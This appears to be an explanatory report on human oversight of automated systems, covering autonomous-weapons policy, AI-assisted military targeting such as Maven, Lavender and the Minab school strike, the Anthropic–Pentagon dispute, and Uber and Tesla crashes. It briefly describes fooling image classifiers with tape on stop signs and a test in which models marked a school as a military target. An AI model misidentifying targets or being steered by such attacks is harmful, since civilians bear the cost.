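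Supporters also claim that autonomous weapons can be more precise, which would spare civilians. This is plausible for aiming, since software doesn't tire or flinch, but less convincing for choosing targets. The missile that killed the F/A-18's pilot was one of the most precise in the world, and it accurately hit a friendly aircraft.

Machine learning makes errors of identification harder to foresee. Engineers can trace why a system with fixed rules acted as it did, even if only after an accident. A trained model has no such rules to trace, and it may misidentify objects with high confidence in scenes unlike those in its training data. Enemies will also try to deceive it. Researchers have made image-recognition software classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign by sticking pieces of tape on it. People are easy to deceive too, but thousands of drones running the same model might all make the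 same mistake at once.

CNAS expects competition to push autonomy further. Large drone swarms would overwhelm human defenders, who would turn to more autonomy, and people could then no longer supervise everything the machines did. Scharre still wants the United States to adopt AI faster and its testing to catch up. He argues that armed forces themselves need rules so that their weapons work as intended.

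### The American rules

The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. Under these definitions, Patriot in automatic mode is autonomous, while a drone that chases a tank its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous, even after its link to the pilot has failed.

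The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Contrary to a common belief, it doesn't ban these weapons or require a human in the loop. Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review most new ones before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems that operators supervise, including those that protect bases and ships from sudden or heavy attacks, are exempt from this senior review.

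How much protection the directive gives depends on who interprets "appropriate". Hawley saw how officials applied an older requirement for "positive human control" over air-defence weapons, which nobody had clearly defined. He writes that in practice they considered it met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

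The directive was still Pentagon policy in April 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Because it is not a law, the Pentagon can waive or rewrite it without asking Congress. The Pentagon currently favours speed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that a strategy published that January created a board with the power to waive non-statutory requirements for testing, contracting and hiring. They also report that the Pentagon's independent testing office, after deep staff cuts, dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

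The government has also opposed limits set by suppliers. The AI company Anthropic insisted on keeping the right to restrict the use of its models in fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk in response. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president ordered an end to contracts with companies that impose such limits. Kane and Chaudhry see problems in letting private firms decide military policy, but doubt that the Pentagon can check the technology well enough to be the only judge of its use.

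### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before any autonomous lethal engagement. Under its proposal, commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond immediately would be exempt.

The number comes from research on how quickly people make sense of a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. People given less than about three seconds understand very little, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. The group presents five seconds as the minimum time needed for human judgement and says that operators also need training, clear displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

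A fixed minimum is easier to enforce than a phrase like "appropriate levels of human judgment", because investigators can check a log. But Patriot, the proposal's main example, fits it badly, because a system that defends against missiles would probably qualify for the exemption. The group also argues that with ten seconds or less, manual control is in practice the same as automatic control, which is an odd basis for a five-second rule. And if the British inquiry was right that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, they had 12 times the proposed minimum and still fired. A pause might have helped more with the F/A-18, if the screen had shown that a launch was about to follow and required approval. The officer would then have learned what the order to bring the launchers to ready meant before the missile left.

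### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. They met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for a review conference, held every five years. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible set of rules.

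Supporters of a treaty wanted the conference to start negotiating one. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. They argued that armies would find the weapons harder to give up once they used them routinely. According to Stop Killer Robots, more than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations.

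The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. It argues that attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm, which is difficult if they do not know exactly what, when and where a weapon will strike. Under such rules, a system like Patriot, which aims at missiles and aircraft, would probably be restricted but not banned.

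The United States and Russia opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News. In earlier rounds of the talks, Russia had said that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, and the United States had preferred voluntary commitments. Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, so the dispute is over whether it is specific enough. A commander who launches a weapon without knowing what it will hit may already be breaking the law, but this is hard to establish without an agreed standard for how much control is enough.

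The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drawing up an instrument and then recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. A News reported that the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

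Supporters could take the negotiations to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a precedent. Governments negotiated it outside the convention after the convention's members failed to agree on a ban. Well over 150 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and in 2025 five European members that border Russia decided to leave.

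## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

The treaty under discussion in Geneva would not cover much of the AI that armies already use to choose targets. The UN talks define an autonomous weapon as a single system that both selects a target and strikes it. Software that only proposes targets therefore falls outside the definition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. Such software, called a decision-support system, gathers, ranks or recommends options while a person formally decides. Armies point to that person as the safeguard. The Israeli campaign in Gaza and the American one in Iran provide some evidence of how much that person can do when software helps produce thousands of targets.

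### How Maven turns data into targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 so that algorithms could search drone video faster than its analysts. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the data-analysis company Palantir took its place. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the project's two main products. The first was a set of computer-vision models trained on huge amounts of drone and satellite imagery to recognise objects such as vehicles. Palantir built the second, the Maven Smart System, which brings many sources of information together on one screen.

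The Maven Smart System takes in more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports. Computer-vision models mark objects that may matter, and large language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents. The software can then propose targets, help staff rank them, and work out which munitions and how much fuel each strike needs. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes staff planning strikes by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

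People make decisions both before and after the software produces a target. Intelligence analysts maintain the records it uses. Afterward, the people who handle the target have traditionally included imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and the crew who launch the weapon. The commander's approval comes near the end and can be only as good as the information from earlier stages.

For a moving vehicle, a reviewer mainly has to check whether the software or the analyst has recognised it correctly. Fixed sites mostly come from lists that the military has compiled over decades, so the reviewer has to check whether an old record is still accurate. Albergotti's sources said that the military's AI was mostly designed to find unknown or moving targets, not to re-examine fixed ones.

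In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which secures its long-term use by the armed forces. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Even an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 13 or 14 strikes on the wrong target.

### What the accuracy figures measure

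The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy date from 2024, when Bloomberg reported that human analysts identified objects correctly about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Bot Mutiny, citing the Intercept's account of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, gives the detection accuracy of Maven's first models as below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10%.

The 60% figure is not a fair estimate of Maven's accuracy in 2026, because developers have had two years to improve the models and such scores depend heavily on the objects, terrain and weather in the test. It also does not mean that 40% of strikes hit the wrong target, because people review what the software finds. The models have probably improved since 2024, but their accuracy still needs to be measured under the conditions in which soldiers now use the system.

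Even with the old figures, the error rate depends on how people and software work together. If an analyst who is right 84% of the time and a model that is right 60% of the time decide independently whether an object is a tank, they will both be wrong in 0.16 × 0.40 = 6.4% of cases. They will disagree in another 43%, and an army that wants the lower error rate needs someone to settle each of those. If the analyst sees the model's answer first, automation bias may make the two agree more often, including when the model is wrong. That would save time, but both could then be wrong in more than 6.4% of cases.

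Recognising an object also does not show that it is a lawful target. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. One of the men in the vehicle, a farm labourer called Barakat, later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians, and it never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in the judgement about who was inside.

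### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that a software system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the army had checked a sample of the names and found that about 10% were wrong. They also said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

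If the 10% estimate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. Checking each name for 20 seconds would take one person about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The bigger problem is that confirming a target is male cannot reveal that he merely shares a name with a militant, so the check would miss most of the mistakes Lavender was likely to make.

The Israeli military denied the account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify each target. The two sides therefore disagree about both what the software did and how carefully people checked it. Neither the officers nor the military has published records that would settle the dispute.

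### Orders to adopt faster

In the United States, the pressure to adopt military AI comes largely from senior leaders. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy set up the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive some testing requirements, and called for new commercial models to reach the department's users within 30 days of public release.

Even many tests run over a month cannot rule out rare errors. Suppose testers tried a new model on 100 targets a day for 30 days and found no mistakes. By the statistical rule of three, the model could still be wrong about one target in 1,000. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, so that rate could mean one wrong target on the first day. Testers would also need to know the right answer in all 3,000 cases, which could take far longer than running the model. By the time they finished, the developer might have released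 another version.

The Pentagon also has less capacity to test weapons because it cut the staff of its independent testing office in 2025. Congress created that office in 1983 to evaluate weapons independently of the officials who buy them. The armed services and their suppliers still test systems, but they have more to lose from a bad result.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers can limit how the military uses their models, as Anthropic tried to do. It had relaxed its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic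 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion.

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military nevertheless used Claude to support operations in Iran after the talks had collapsed. In June the president extended the policy beyond Anthropic with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders an end to contracts with companies that impose such limits.

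Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company. The judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

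The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude once it was in use. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the appeals court still found a risk because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

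Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before making the formal determination, and argued that the ruling would discourage companies from building in safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government urged it to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

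Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. He argued that the Pentagon's suppliers include weapons developers, who cannot depend on a model they are not allowed to use to develop weapons. That is a serious objection to letting a supplier veto uses of its model, but it applies to broader restrictions than the two in the court's opinion. Anthropic says today's models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons.

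Neither of Anthropic's two prohibitions would necessarily apply to a system such as Maven, in which people approve each target. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both, it could have used Claude to help prepare target lists faster than people could check them.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, attributes the strike to two American Tomahawk missiles and puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

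Other death counts differ. In April, the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156, including 120 students and 26 teachers, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). In March, The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) had reported at least 175 deaths. Early Iranian claims ranged from 168 to 180, without independent confirmation, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026).

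The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, would lead a formal investigation. Unnamed officials later said it had been almost complete for months. In October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing.

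A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission also found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Its report is not legally binding. Most of what the public knows about the Pentagon's internal failures comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously, some of whom were directly involved in the investigation.

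The failures began with an old American targeting record that still classified the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. News organisations reported in March that a preliminary inquiry had traced the mistake to outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school's grounds were part of a neighbouring Iranian naval base until 2015, but by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the two. A 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website, and online maps labelled it as a school.

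At least one intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a computer system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. Like the Boeing employees' questions about a single faulty sensor, the analyst's warning did not reach the people who could have acted on it. The record in the main database stayed wrong for almost seven more years.

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which left staff less time to finalise targets. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. The Minab site entered the system with its old classification and appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. It is unclear from the officials' account whether the software's ranking or a planner's choice put it there.

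Staff would normally have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Former military officials told Albergotti that a reviewer who noticed an anomaly could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. A reviewer who saw only a recent image and a record that listed the site as a base might not have noticed anything strange.

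Some Centcom staff also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although the officials could not explain why. If those staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound, they showed automation bias. Some of the people who were supposed to be checking were relying on Maven, whereas Boeing had relied on pilots to catch the 737 MAX software's mistakes.

Another check on strikes came from teams that mapped civilian sites near targets and proposed less dangerous ways to strike. The Biden administration built up these teams after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Hegseth cut them by about 90%, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. None of their staff reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. Such a review was routine but not mandatory,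 and the officials did not know whether it would have raised doubts about the site.

The deadline explains why staff had little time in February, but not why the record had gone uncorrected since 2019. If an analyst needs two hours to compare old and new images of a fixed site and search for it online, checking 1,000 sites would take 2,000 hours, or one week's work for 50 analysts. Fixed sites stay on target lists for years, so most of that work could be done before a war begins. Even if the checks found only one school, the effort would be small compared with more than 150 deaths.

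### Whether AI was to blame

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people, who had built the target list, failed to notice the changes in the satellite images and missed public information about the school. An internet search could have prevented the strike, and Reuters found the school even in Iranian business listings. Albergotti thinks AI probably would not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts can.

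Palantir also rejected the blame, saying that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that people who use such tools often come to expect more than the contracts promise.

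Both defences are convincing about where the error came from. Nobody has shown that Maven invented the military classification or misread an image, and the site could have stayed on a target list without any AI. The defences are less convincing about why nobody caught it. Officials involved in the investigation named overreliance on AI as one cause, along with old data, rushed planning and staff cuts. Maven made it possible to prepare a long list of targets quickly, but it did not speed up checking whether each record was still true.

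After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This supports Albergotti's view that AI could help prevent such mistakes. Their addition also suggests that Maven had not been doing this check when staff expected it to.

However, AI may be less reliable at this task than Albergotti assumed. In November 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI gave 14 general-purpose models satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark or list military targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69% of regular tests, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report. Results varied considerably between developers.

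According to a Bulgarian report, *Цивилни, линейки и училища са военни цели*, OpenAI's models were among the best in the study, though they too made mistakes. Anthropic replied that the study measured Claude's ability to recognise images, not its competence in real military operations, and that the simulated uses broke the company's rules.

Vals AI did not test Maven, and marking targets on an image is a different task from comparing the image with an older one or searching the internet for a school. But the images were recent, so outdated data cannot have caused the models' mistakes. A commander who used such a model to double-check the Minab record would often have received a wrong confirmation.

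### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

One strike cannot show whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous for civilians overall. Airwars tried to find out by looking at Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. The group has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007. In November 2026 it published a comparison of the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, and the deaths per strike follow from them:

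| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from the higher number of deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about nine in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

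Shortly before Maven arrived in Somalia, President Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the earlier requirement that American forces be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. At about the same time, the military began using private contractors more. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes, more deaths per strike, or both, even without Maven.

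Maven may still have contributed, since its purpose was to find more targets and speed up strikes, and the number of strikes rose. Conditions in Somalia also favoured early adoption. Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts. Manson writes that the operational risks of mistakes were lower there, though these were risks to the military rather than to Somali civilians.

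The figures do not show that AI reduced harm to civilians either. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven was critical to protecting civilians in war, but Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Better targeting might have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused, but comparing totals cannot show whether it did.

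To separate Maven's effect from the others, researchers would need to know which strikes used it and compare them with similar strikes under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven. In 2024, however, Centcom's chief technology officer said that it had helped find the targets of American strikes in Iraq. Airwars describes this as the military's first such public statement about individual strikes. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

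## Driver assistance and robotaxis

Outsiders can study automated cars more closely than military targeting software because companies must report many of their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator. Companies and their critics still disagree about how safe the cars are. The term "self-driving" adds to the confusion because people use it for both cars that need a driver's constant attention and cars that need no driver.

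Driver assistance software can steer, brake and keep a distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible for avoiding hazards. An automated driving system does all the driving within set limits, such as the mapped streets of one city in good weather. Engineers grade cars from Level 0, with no automation, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. At Level 3 someone must be ready to take over when the car signals, and at Level 4 nobody has to, as long as the car stays within its limits.

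| Arrangement | Who drives | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot | Software and driver together | The driver watches constantly and takes over when needed |
| Test car or supervised robotaxi | Software | An employee in the car watches and intervenes |
| Driverless robotaxi with remote assistance | Software | A distant employee answers questions about unclear situations |
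| Remote driving | A distant employee | The employee steers and brakes over a data link |

A person watching from inside the car is on the loop, while a remote assistant is briefly in the loop whenever the car waits for an answer. Most robotaxi companies let remote workers advise the software but not drive, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Tesla also lets its remote workers take the controls.

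### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee was sitting in the driver's seat to prevent such a crash.

Uber was losing money heavily and was under pressure to show progress on driverless cars, which could eliminate the cost of paying drivers. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December. According to New York Times reporting summarised by Autofile (2018), Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions by the human driver. Waymo, Google's sister company, reported about 5,600 miles between interventions in California, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the companies drove on different roads.

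Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the project. The Arizona team wanted to demonstrate progress during his planned visit by giving him a ride without human intervention, according to the Times report quoted by Boing Boing (2018). Some people inside the company were worried. Sherman (2018) quotes a complaint in an internal email that a car was "damaged nearly every other day" in February.

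The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but does not regulate carmakers. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how Uber had reduced the safeguards in its tests. Until autumn 2017, two employees rode in each car, one ready to take over and the other recording unusual events on a laptop. Uber then introduced a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which it said allowed it to run more test cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet and had no colleague to notice a lapse.

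Uber had also weakened the automatic braking. The car, a Volvo, had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar might have interfered with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. When a hazard called for very hard braking, Uber's software waited one second in case of a false alarm, or to let the operator act, but it did not alert the operator when this pause began. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash after the pause, the car sounded an alert and slowed only gradually, although braking hard would still have reduced the impact.

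The car's sensors picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, even though its operators routinely met people who did. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

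Volvo simulated the crash 20 times with the car's factory system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre's track test also found that the system would avoid the crash or greatly reduce the car's speed.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had looked down for nearly a third of the trip while her phone streamed a television show. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Her lawyers later argued that she had only been listening to the show and was checking work messages. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to prevent the crash or make it less severe.

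The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which tends to be worse when a system rarely fails. But Uber's system failed fairly often. Vasquez's route was an 11-mile loop, which she had completed 73 times in autonomous mode. Even at the company's target of 13 miles per intervention, an operator would have had to step in almost once a lap. Parasuraman's laboratory experiments are a better parallel, because people in them became complacent about software that missed faults every few minutes but behaved consistently.

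Uber could have discovered the problem earlier, because a camera filmed each operator. But supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez, who received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

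Uber restored the missing safeguards within nine months. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, after changing the frequency of its own radars to resolve the conflict with the Volvo's radar.

### The moral crumple zone

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Safety advocates quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) objected that her employer and the designers of the car and the road faced no such charge. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation.

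The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this pattern the "moral crumple zone", a term she explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had only limited control over a system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the company and the technology. Elish finds the pattern in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

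Vasquez fits the description only partly, because she had more control than it implies. Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had been looking at the road, and Uber had told its operators not to use their phones. *I'm the Operator*, a Wired feature about Vasquez reprinted by the True Story Award, mentions a poster in Uber's garage that warned against looking at a phone while driving. But Uber decided how many people watched the road, whether anyone checked on them, and what the brakes would do if an operator failed.

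The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website about human perception, argues that this contradicts the NTSB's own analysis, in which the agency stressed how badly people monitor automated systems. This is a fair criticism of how the NTSB ranked the causes, but it does not show that Vasquez bore no responsibility. She looked down for a third of the trip, which is more than the ordinary lapse of attention that psychologists study. Uber's choices mattered more for preventing the next crash, because replacing one distracted operator would have left every other car with the same weak safeguards.

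### Tesla's supervised cars

A civil jury can split the blame between a driver and a company. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury held him two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) puts the total at more than $240 million. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal.

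Regulators and investigators had warned about inattentive drivers for years. The NTSB found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to Tesla crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it asked manufacturers to develop better ways to detect when drivers stop paying attention. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's attention warnings. NHTSA closed its investigation the following April, having identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system appeared to have played a part. Tesla's drivers are customers, unlike Uber's operators, who had at least three weeks of training and were paid to watch the road.

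Tesla claims that its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), makes driving much safer. The version it sells to the public still requires constant supervision. A June letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), drawing on a Reuters investigation, lists several flaws in Tesla's statistics. Tesla compared crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars with a broader category of American crashes, those in which a vehicle had to be towed. It also compared its cars with the average car on the road, which is older and has fewer safety features.

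Tesla's crash statistics for FSD also leave out some crashes in which the driver noticed danger and took over. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers a car into danger and the driver takes over six seconds before the collision, Tesla does not count it as an FSD crash. This creates a small moral crumple zone, because the failed rescue counts as human driving even though Tesla asks drivers to take over.

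Better statistics would still measure the driver and the software together. If the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and drivers correct 99% of them, a crash happens every 100,000 miles. The crash rate would be the same if the software made a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers corrected 90% of them. But if a company removed the driver, the first car would crash ten times as often as the second.

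The most recent crash figures are discouraging but hard to interpret. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post critical of Tesla, counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance between January and September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Heavier use explains part of the increase, but Motorhead calculates that crashes grew faster than miles driven. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly on. Redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about them.

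### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had told investors the service would reach half the US population by the end of the year. By then it operated only in Austin, apart from a version with human drivers around San Francisco. On 22 January 2026 the company began offering rides without monitors in "a few" cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026).

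Tesla had by then reported 14 crashes. Gioino estimates that the fleet had driven about 800,000 miles by mid-January, which works out to one crash per 57,000 miles. With only 14 crashes, chance could have made that rate somewhat high or low. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, the 95% Poisson confidence interval is one crash per 34,000 to 105,000 miles.

| Drivers and type of crash | Miles per crash | Crashes expected in 800,000 miles |
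|---|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxis, all reported crashes | 57,000 | 14 (actual) |
| Human drivers, minor collisions, according to Tesla | 229,000 | 3.5 |
| Human drivers, with an allowance for unreported crashes | 200,000 | 4 |
| Human drivers, crashes reported to police | 500,000 | 1.6 |

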